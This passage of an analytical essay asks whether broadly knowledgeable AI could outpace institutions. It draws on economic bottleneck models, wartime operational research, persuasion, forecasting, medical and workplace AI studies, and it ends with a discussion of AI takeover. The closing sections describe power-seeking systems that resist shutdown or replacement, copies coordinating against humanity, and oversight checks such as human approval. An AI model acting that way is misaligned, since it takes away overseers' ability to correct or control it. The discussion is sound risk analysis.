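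Hayek wrote that local knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it are left to the person who has it, or made with that person's active cooperation. A model that asks good questions can get the cooperation of people who want the plan to work. It will have more trouble with a baker who expects to lose his job because of the plan. Even if he answers truthfully, he can leave out anything the model didn't ask about.

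### Who may pool the facts

Connecting a model to one company's files gives that company an advantage. To contain more knowledge than any institution, a system would have to combine the private knowledge of many. The potential gain is large. Suppose 20 drug companies each spent $1 million discovering that the same compound is toxic, and none published the result. A model with access to all their files would have saved 19 of them the money. But the first company to discover this would have little reason to share it, because it would have paid for the research alone and would be helping its competitors.

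AI companies are in an unusual position because competing firms send their documents to the same model. The supplier's promises determine whether it may combine them. If it keeps each customer's data separate, as Anthropic says it did with Mestre's, one model handles a whole industry's secrets without combining them. If customers suspect otherwise, they can leave. The Insider reports that Mestre is winding down the projects he worked on with Claude and switching to other companies' models, although nobody has shown that Anthropic did what he fears.

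The law is another obstacle. In many countries, competing firms that tell each other their planned prices can be prosecuted for collusion, and doing so through a shared model might not make it legal. Hospitals need a legal basis to share patients' records. A government could order firms to hand over their files, but making firms keep honest and complete files would be harder once they knew who would read them.

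In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, sharing the general knowledge people produce more widely makes everyone better off and lets AI become more accurate before general knowledge collapses. This applies to facts that are useful to everyone, like the toxic compound. Hayek's shipper, however, relies on a market that lets him profit from what he knows before prices reflect it. If every trader learned of the half-empty ship from an AI model as soon as he found it, the space would fill faster, but he would earn nothing for finding it and might stop looking. Anyone who wants to pool such facts in an AI model will need another way to pay the people who find them.

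## From a good idea to a result in the world

Premise 5 is that the gains from combining knowledge turn into power faster than institutions can match. For that to happen, a combination has to change something outside the model. Somebody has to test the drug, reset the fuse or win over the voter, and this can take much longer than having the idea.

### One fast step among slow ones

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and the researchers spend half of them reading, planning and analysing data. If a model does those tasks ten times as fast, they take 5 days instead of 50. The project then takes 55 days, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. In general, if *s* is the share of time spent on the tasks that AI takes over and *k* is how many times faster it does them, then

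speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Raising *k* from 10 to 1,000 only shortens the project to just over 50 days, and no value of *k* can more than double the overall speed, because the other 50 days remain. If AI can do 90% of the work, the limit rises to a tenfold speed-up.

Widening the range of tasks a model can do therefore helps more than doing the same ones even faster, and broad knowledge makes that possible. A drug project needs a chemist, a statistician and someone who knows the regulator's rules. A model that knows all three fields can take over more of the project than one that knows only chemistry, which can do only the chemist's desk work. But breadth adds only the tasks for which knowledge is enough. Someone still has to do laboratory work such as keeping the cells alive, and the models in the novice laboratory trial gave at most modest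 help with it.

The formula assumes that people do the tasks one after another, that the AI's work is as good as theirs, and that the list of tasks stays fixed. But the list can grow or shrink. If people need 20 days to check the model's work, the project takes 75 days and the speed-up falls to 1.3. If the model's simulations are good enough to replace half the laboratory work, the project takes 30 days and the speed-up is 3.3, which is above the formula's limit of 2.

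Checking may take a lot of time, because small errors matter more in research than on an exam. In his lecture, Jones pointed out that 98% is an excellent score on a mathematics test, but a rocket will fail if 2% of its system fails.

### Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out a more general version. To predict what AI will do for a field, he argues, one has to know what share of the research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. He combines the output *r* of each task into a total:

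total output = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The number *θ* (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose two equally important tasks have outputs of 1 and 10. If *θ* is 1, the total is their ordinary average, 5.5. If *θ* is −1, the total is their harmonic mean, about 1.8, and even an infinite increase in the larger output would raise it only to 2. As *θ* falls further, the total approaches 1, the smaller output.

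Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated *θ* for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But they compared the people on research teams, so the figure could be different for machines.

Jones also lets a laboratory move its money to wherever it does most good. If machines become *λ* times as productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by

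(1 − s × (1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here *s* is the share of research spending that goes to machines instead of people. When *θ* is extremely negative, *b* is almost 1 and this becomes the simple formula. When *θ* is −1, *b* is 1/2, and the limits are higher because a laboratory can partly make up for running fewer experiments by analysing them better.

Salaries take about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones sets *s* at one-third. Infinitely good machines would then make research 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times in the simple formula. Much of that third pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as telescopes, which AI can't replace. If AI can do only half of what the machines do, research would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

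These figures are based on humans still doing all the human tasks. If infinitely good AI also took over a quarter of those tasks, research could become up to 4 times as fast, or up to 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. For research to become ten times as fast, AI would have to take over roughly half of what researchers now do, however good it is at other tasks.

Jones supports this with the history of computing. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in fifty years, while by his figures economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. Economists can run a regression in seconds that would take a lifetime by hand, but he doubts that economics now advances ten times as fast.

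The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI, because statistical software does one kind of task, while a language model can also read papers, write code and plan experiments. A machine that keeps taking over new tasks raises *s*, which is how Jones gets his very large numbers. But he notes that bottlenecks also exist between industries. Even if software research became ten times as fast, economic growth would depend heavily on industries where progress stayed slow, such as construction and health care.

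A modest acceleration in growth would still greatly improve people's lives. Over 150 years, living standards rise about 15-fold at 1.8% annual growth and about 47-fold at 2.6%. But institutions would have decades to adapt, so this offers little support for premise 5.

### Blackett and the U-boats

In the Second World War, scientists in Britain turned ideas into results much faster than the bottleneck argument might suggest. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland, led groups that studied military operations and how to improve them, which became known as operational research. Their staff came from fields ranging from physics to botany, according to *OR in the Atlantic* on the history blog Naval Gazing.

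Only about 1% of British air attacks on German submarines, or U-boats, sank the submarine. U-boat crews usually saw the aircraft coming and dived. On average, a boat had been out of sight for about 50 seconds when the aircraft attacked. It dived at 2 feet a second, so Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted U-boats, set its depth charges to explode at 100 feet.

E. J. Williams, a physicist working with Blackett, realised that the average U-boat was too hard to hit to be worth attacking, according to McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*. A depth charge had to explode within about 25 feet of a U-boat to destroy it. A boat that had been underwater for 50 seconds had turned in an unknown direction and, at 6 feet a second, could be anywhere within 300 feet of where it dived. One charge at exactly the right depth would cover less than 1% of that circle.

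In 40% of attacks, however, the boat's crew had noticed the aircraft late, and the boat was still on or near the surface. In these attacks the aim was good, but the charges exploded much too deep. Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet and stopped attacking boats that had been out of sight for more than 30 seconds. Naval Gazing reports that the kill rate rose sevenfold. Part of that rise may come from leaving out hopeless attacks, which raises the success rate even if no more boats sink. If half the attacks had been hopeless, dropping them would have doubled the rate.

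Working out how many merchant ships should sail together in a convoy took more analysis. Blackett found that a convoy lost about the same number of ships whatever its size, so each ship was safer in a large one. His finding went against Royal Navy doctrine. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, part of a US Navy analysis of the submarine war, gives figures for attacks by groups of U-boats in 1941 and 1942. Convoys of 15 to 24 ships lost an average of 4.8 ships per attack, almost a quarter of the convoy. Convoys of 45 to 54 lost 4.9, or about a tenth. These averages come from only eight attacks on the smaller convoys and seven on the larger ones.

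A typical torpedo could pass through only three or four columns of ships before it ran out of range, so adding more columns gave it no more targets. Large convoys were also not much easier to find. US analysts estimated that the distance at which a U-boat could detect a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships, so doubling a convoy's size increased the distance by only 26%.

Suppose 600 ships cross the Atlantic in 20 convoys of 30. U-boats find five of the convoys and sink five ships in each attack, for a total of 25. If the same ships sail in 10 convoys of 60, U-boats find about 3.15 convoys on average and sink about 16 ships. Large convoys are also easier to protect because escorts guard the edge, and a convoy twice as long and twice as wide holds four times as many ships but has only twice as much edge.

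Blackett recommended larger convoys only after asking himself what size of convoy he would want his children to cross the Atlantic in. The navy took his advice, and McCue reports that losses of ships in convoy fell dramatically. The Allies were also getting more long-range aircraft and better radar, so larger convoys can't account for the whole fall.

### What Blackett had besides ideas

These successes don't show the value of broad knowledge, because neither solution needed botany or advanced physics. Both used averages, percentages and some geometry. The scientists contributed the habit of asking whether a number measured the right thing. For example, guns on merchant ships shot down the attacking aircraft in only 4% of attacks, so the guns looked like a waste of money. The analysts then compared how often ships sank, and found that firing back at level bombers cut the risk from 25% to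 10% by spoiling their aim.

The scientists also had the navy's and air force's records. When the physicist Philip Morse started similar work for the US Navy, officers showed him a room full of reports on every action against submarines, real or imagined. An equally able mathematician outside the military, without access to those records, could not have known that 40% of U-boats were still near the surface.

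The scientists also had access to commanders. Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). He led its new research section from June and a department at the Admiralty from January 1942. The Air Ministry stresses that these sections belonged to the commands they served and that scientists and staff officers produced many of the results together. According to Blackett, the scientists found most of the really important problems themselves. Nobody would have asked them to solve a problem that the officers had not noticed.

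Similar ideas had achieved much less in the First World War. Thomas Edison studied statistics on German submarines to plan safer movements for merchant ships, but the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* cites a later judgement that his work had no lasting effect on the US Navy. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* mentions a civilian's mathematical study of warfare from 1916 whose practical uses also seem to have gone unnoticed. In both cases the armed forces made little use of useful analysis, though lack of access may not be the only reason.

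Even Blackett did not always get his way. His team studied whether heavy bombers should attack German cities, U-boat bases or shipyards, protect convoys, or search for U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. It found that bombing the bases would achieve almost nothing. But the air force had built the bombers to attack Germany, and the choice involved rivalries between services and allies as well as moral questions. Air Marshal John Slessor, who opposed sending more bombers to the bay, later wrote that nobody could forecast the result of a battle "by doing sums". The Allies came close to the right allocation only because the Americans insisted on how American-built aircraft should be used.

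The depth-charge setting was much easier to change. The aircraft, charges and trained crews already existed, and no service lost anything if the charges exploded at 25 feet. Analysis was nearly all the remaining work, so *s* in the speed-up formula was close to 1. A language model with the same records might well find such a mistake, but a commander would still have to agree to change the setting.

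### Fields where most of the work is on a computer

Software is the closest modern equivalent. An AI agent can write a program, run it, see it fail and try again without waiting for anyone to build anything. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) contrasts this with drugs and computer chips, which require physical processes to test. Jones makes the same distinction and adds pure mathematics to the fields where AI could speed up research enormously.

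But after a program is finished, people still have to start using it. A hospital that receives a better appointment system has to move its patients' records and train its staff. Mathematics faces even fewer delays, since a proof is complete once others have checked it, but most theorems have little effect outside mathematics.

### Persuasion

A model can try to change someone's opinion immediately, without a laboratory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

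The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

In another experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight more hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. But the difference disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds.

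The AI's speed let it make about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

Superior knowledge alone doesn't explain the result, because the slowed model knew just as much and only tied. Breadth probably still helped. The model could argue any of the ten issues without preparing, while the debaters needed hours of research to do equally well at the same speed. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, a restriction that rarely exists outside an experiment.

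The last experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser whose company had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Among those who answered the opinion questions, a median of 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received a new bonus to donate, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

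A few points can decide a close election, and a campaign could time its conversations for the week before the vote. But it would first have to get people to talk. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to spend with a stranger from a political campaign. Reaching voters and keeping their attention could therefore be the bottleneck, even if the AI is extremely good at conversation.

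### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people or models give probabilities for events such as elections, wars and price changes. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

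In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, still led AI models on its test, ForecastBench. They scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. A system with broad knowledge should do well on the questions because they cover so many subjects. If the trend at the time continued, the institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026. A system from the British company Mantic had already come eighth among several hundred entrants in a tournament on Metaculus in summer 2025.

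These results suggest that knowing more than any human was not enough for the models to forecast better than the best humans. Forecasters also have to judge how much weight to give each fact. The models have improved since 2025, so this may no longer hold them back.

Even an excellent forecast changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Suppose a shop will order extra stock if the chance of a dock strike is above 50%. A better forecast that raises the chance from 45% to 55% changes the order, but one that raises it from 60% to 70% doesn't. Someone with the authority to place the order also has to believe the forecast. Williams and Blackett's predictions about the Bay of Biscay turned out more right than wrong, but that did not persuade Slessor.

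### Drug development

In drug development, most of the time goes on finding out whether an idea is true. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had taken people years of laboratory work. In his lecture, Jones called it a huge achievement but did not expect it to speed up the discovery of cancer drugs tenfold. Researchers still have to find a compound that acts on the protein without doing too much harm, and test it in cells, animals and people.

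In 2021, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, published an analysis of drugs that companies had tested over the previous decade. The successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval. The first phase, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years. The second, which looks for early signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years, and the large final trials took 3.3. Regulators' reviews took 1.3 years.

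If the work before human trials takes another five years, the whole process takes 15.5 years. An AI that did that work ten times as fast would shorten the total to 11 years, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Doing the work instantly would increase the overall speed-up to only about 1.5 times.

Better knowledge could help more by preventing failures. In the same analysis, only 7.9% of the drugs that entered human trials eventually won approval, and the second phase had the lowest success rate, at 28.9%. If AI could choose candidates well enough to raise that rate to 50%, and the other rates stayed the same, 13.6% would win approval. Companies would get about 70% more approved drugs from the same number of first-phase trials, even if no trial ran faster. Combining knowledge from several fields might help most in choosing candidates, provided that the knowledge exists. Many drugs fail because nobody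 understands the disease well enough, and AI cannot learn undiscovered facts by reading.

Some of the delay depends on how many patients are in the trial. Suppose a trial of a drug to prevent strokes needs to record 200 strokes, and 2% of the patients have one each year. The researchers could follow 5,000 people for two years or 10,000 people for one. A company with more money and more hospitals can therefore finish sooner, but it would still have to wait five years to learn whether the drug causes harm after that long.

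The COVID-19 vaccines showed how far institutions can shorten the process when they treat it as urgent. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Companies overlapped steps that they normally take one after another, governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the results, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough cases.

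## Broad systems compared with specialised institutions

The second half of premise 5 is that institutions can't match the gains a broad system makes. A fair test has to compare the system with institutions, such as the companies and governments that got COVID-19 vaccines authorised within a year. Most studies compare a model with individuals, because recruiting twenty doctors is much easier than recruiting a hospital.

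### Doctors without a hospital

In 2025, Microsoft researchers described frontier models as combining a generalist's range with a specialist's depth in medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested a diagnostic system built on such models with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a doctor or an AI system first reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, the model makes up a plausible one.

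The 21 doctors in the comparison had a median of 12 years' experience and worked on the 56 most recent cases. They diagnosed 19.9% correctly on average, and the best of them reached 41%. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3, diagnosed about 80% of all 304 cases correctly and spent less on tests than the doctors did. Its most accurate setting reached 85.5% but cost more. Without Microsoft's additions, o3 reached 78.6%. That model came out in early 2025, so these figures are out of date.

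Nori and colleagues tested 21 doctors under conditions few hospitals would impose. All the doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They could not use search engines or other online references, because the answers to the cases are published online. They were also asked to complete as many cases as possible, and spent about 12 minutes on each.

A hospital can diagnose these cases without having one doctor who could solve half of them, provided that somebody there recognises each disease and the patient reaches that person. Doctors had reached the diagnoses that the test counted as correct, often with help from specialists and a pathology laboratory. But the journal picks cases that have an answer, so this doesn't show that hospitals solve every hard case. Nori and colleagues ask whether a team of generalists and specialists would be the better comparison, but they did not test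 one.

Microsoft's system also imitates a panel of five doctors, all played by one model. One of them argues against the favourite diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. By itself, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795. The panel raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, though for o3 it mainly lowered costs. A system that holds all the medical knowledge can still gain from imitating some of the arguments that specialists have with one another.

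A later study tested a model inside an institution, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI and Penda published the results, from nearly 40,000 patient visits, in July 2025. Some clinicians had software in which a model checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the study at least compares clinicians who had the same support from a clinic, with and without a model.

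### One person with AI against a team of two

Companies do much of their work in teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that compared teams with individuals who had AI. It reported on 776 professionals, while the journal version analyses 791.

Participants worked for a day in mid-2024 on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored their proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which group had written them.

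One person with GPT-4 did about as well as two people without it. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical proposal from a pair without AI would beat about 60% of those from individuals without it, and a typical proposal from an individual with AI would beat about 65%.

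AI also narrowed the divide between departments. Without it, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market ideas, but both produced more balanced proposals when they used it. This is relevant to premise 2 because P&G's executives had complained that the two departments had different cultures and struggled to find time to meet. Here, AI gave staff some of the benefit of a meeting without the effort of coordinating one.

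One explanation is that the model supplied what each person didn't know. Another is that GPT-4 writes balanced proposals for everybody, with a paragraph about materials and another about customers. The experts' separate ratings of feasibility support the main result, but a feasible proposal is still far from a product. AI also helped people come up with better ideas without making them better at choosing among them, a problem Schwartz also had with Claude.

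A pair is also much smaller than an institution. Everyone in the experiment worked for P&G, and those who worked alone had been there for about 12 years on average. They already knew its products and customers. The experiment compares two ways of organising work inside one company, so it provides little evidence of how well an outsider with GPT-4 would compete with P&G.

### Where the help runs out

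Research and commercial staff at P&G often work together, so neither group was very far from the other's field. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens as the distance between fields grows. Its experiment involved 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology company, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’*.

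Fortune (2026) describes three groups of participants. Web analysts regularly wrote articles for the company's website. Marketing specialists did related work but didn't usually write such articles. Data scientists and software developers did unrelated work. Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools and some without.

Marketers who used AI nearly matched the regular writers at planning, according to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*. Expertise mattered more for writing, and the people furthest from the field gained little. Charter also reports that workers could do adjacent tasks with AI before hitting what the researchers call the "GenAI wall", the point beyond which AI can't make up for missing expertise.

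If the researchers divided the 78 people evenly by job and by whether they had AI, each group had only 13 members, too few to say exactly where the wall is. Accounts also differ on how completely the marketers caught up at writing.

The results fit those from P&G, where participants produced a proposal, a task closer to planning an article than to writing one. But the wall is a limit on people using a model. The developers had the same tools as the marketers and were presumably worse at spotting problems in a draft. A model working alone might have written a better article than a developer did with its help.

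The experiment suggests that AI can blur the line between a company's neighbouring departments sooner than it can replace a distant one. According to an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, marketing, sales and product teams have separate budgets and different amounts of power, as well as different expertise. A salesperson who learns from a model how to redesign a product still doesn't have the authority to order the factory to make it.

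### The same-tools argument

P&G and IG Group both gave the AI to their own staff. If institutions generally do this, premise 5 is doubtful. An institution with the model has the model's full breadth as well as its own specialists, private files, equipment and legal authority. It should be able to do anything an outsider can do with the same model, and more. On this argument, breadth makes everyone more capable but gives nobody an advantage over institutions.

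The distinction matters because power over a rival depends on relative capability. Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a contract, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. Each starts with a 50% chance. If AI triples the capability of both, their chances don't change, but if it triples the capability of only one, that company's chance rises to 75%.

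Still, the same tool can help some users more than others. At P&G, AI raised individuals' scores by 0.37 standard deviations and pairs' scores by 0.15. With AI, the advantage of working in a pair shrank from 0.24 to 0.02. Some of this difference may be due to chance, but it makes sense that a person who has no chemist to ask gains more from an AI system that can answer chemistry questions.

A criminal group of three people may gain more from a broad model than a ministry that already employs every kind of specialist. The group would still be much weaker than the ministry in most ways, but to break into the ministry's computers it needs to find only one weakness, while the ministry has to find and fix them all. A broad model can therefore make institutions easier to harm even if they keep their overall advantage.

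The same-tools argument also depends on institutions having access to the model, using it well enough and soon enough, and being able to trust it to work for them.

### Access for a few

In 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, one of its most capable models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to worry that the wrong people would use it to attack computer systems. They were also concerned that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Access to a model can therefore be limited even if its maker would like to sell it to everyone.

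The same-tools argument fails for a bank that can't get such a model, because the bank can't use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems. But the governments and companies that do have access are institutions too, so restricted access gives some institutions an advantage over others, and over everyone outside them. That supports a version of premise 5 in which the people who control the machine gain the power.

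*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how such an explosion could weaken checks on power. Someone with secret access to a very capable system could use it to target and persuade important decision-makers. Today, soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to collect taxes. If machines later did much of the work of government, someone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate. The paper also notes that checks on power could survive better if the technology spreads.

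Wider access has its own dangers, including the three-person criminal group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither wide nor concentrated access is automatically safe, and that concentrated access alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction, such as courts and elections, would fail to stop it.

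### Institutions that are slow to change

Many institutions that have access to a model will be slow to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give examples in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. GPT-5 later raised the figure considerably by automatically selecting when to use this kind of reasoning. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

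Using a model doesn't guarantee much benefit either. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The model is old and the doctors had little training in using it, but the trial shows that a professional with a model can do worse than the model alone.

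If everyone adopts AI slowly, its effects will be gradual and institutions will have time to adjust, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a new company or a hostile state could adopt it faster than its rivals and gain an advantage, even though they could all buy the same model. The advantage would be largest in fields with few physical bottlenecks, such as software.

In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) identify three main ways AI could alter the balance of power. It could affect military deterrence, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand and adapt to change. They work for OpenAI, which sells the technology, but some sceptics of an AI race also emphasise adoption. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quoted in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, thinks the United States should focus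 on spreading AI through its economy instead of trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

### A system with aims of its own

The same-tools argument assumes that the model is a tool. If a system pursued aims that its owners had not chosen, giving a copy to every ministry would not balance anything, because the copies would have the same weights and might well have the same aims. Each ministry would also have connected its copy to its own files, giving the system much of the private and local knowledge that a model trained on public text lacks, and might have let it approve payments.

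*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a common argument for why such a system might seek power. Whatever its goal, it will usually be more likely to succeed with more resources and if nobody switches it off. It doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would have a reason to acquire more computers. Competition could also favour systems that seek power, because those that give it less weight would tend to lose influence to those that give it more.

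A system may have a reason to seek power but lack the ability to get it. An institution could limit each model's access, require a person to approve important actions, and use models from different companies to check one another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI in this way without first giving it the right values, and that doing so doesn't seem especially hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took nearly the opposite view of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

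Breadth matters less here than the system's aims and access. A program that knew only how to break into computers could do great damage if it had the wrong aims. A system that knew every field but could only answer questions on a screen would have to persuade somebody to act for it.

### Bostrom, Karnofsky and Amodei on power

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known case that one AI system could overpower every institution. He argued that the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. His account of how fast a system improves can be written as

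rate of improvement = effort put into improving it / difficulty of improving it

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving a system "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". If the system does most of the work on itself, the effort grows as it becomes more intelligent. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant, but only linearly if the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence.

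Whether institutions can catch up depends on how fast AI capability grows. If capability doubles every month, a project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its closest rival. If it doubles every two years, the same lead makes the project only about 19% more capable. Bostrom's argument depends on improvement becoming very fast before rivals can copy it. It doesn't require a system to start with broad skills, because one that was good only at AI research could begin the process and acquire other skills later.

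Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) addresses when to build such a system, not how it would gain power. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and considers what would be best for people already alive. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Olle Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the paper mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. The pause would work only if developers could still hold the system back once it is capable, and an unfriendly superintelligence might not let them.

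Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He thought these copies could win if they worked together against humanity, partly by recruiting human helpers and developing new technology.

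Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies having a common aim and on people failing to stop them while they are still vulnerable. It requires human-level skill and large numbers of copies, so breadth is useful but not essential. Large numbers help most when the work divides easily. A hundred million copies can read a hundred million documents at once, but they can't finish a five-year safety trial in a week. In 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which builds the kind of system he warned about.

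In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) gives breadth a larger role. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. AI systems can also work hundreds of times faster than people. He then asks how the national security adviser of a major state should respond. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that such a country may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

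The risks Amodei discusses include systems that develop goals of their own, small groups that use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and governments that use it to impose totalitarian rule. The same-tools argument partly answers the risk from governments, if other governments have comparable systems, but it is a weaker answer to the risk from small groups.

The comparison with a country assumes that millions of copies would act together and have ways to affect the world. A real country has farms, power stations and an army, whereas the copies in a data centre would at first depend on people for electricity. Those people could cut off the power if they recognised the danger in time and were willing to lose the copies' services.

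Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions slow experiments, missing data and legal restrictions among the limits on what such systems could achieve. Amodei expected them to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speed-up, far less than the difference in working speed between these systems and human scientists.

His newer forecasts also allow for a delay between capability and disruption. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he thinks AI may be more capable than everyone in one to two years, but expects it to take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He also says continued exponential progress isn't certain. He therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about how long the delay will be.

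### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but slowly and under human control. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and deny that a more capable system automatically has more of it. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that people and institutions must make choices before even a capable system can exercise power.

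Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people today can do far more than their ancestors because they have better tools, not because their brains have changed. Since AI is another such tool, they think the useful comparison is often between AI alone and trained people who also have AI. This gives the same-tools argument a more general basis, though the argument still depends on people using the tools well.

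Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to social change into four stages: researchers invent a method (such as a language model), companies turn it into products (such as a code editor that uses one), individuals start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better model shortens only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect even a self-improving system to become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because improving its design would not remove the obstacles outside it.

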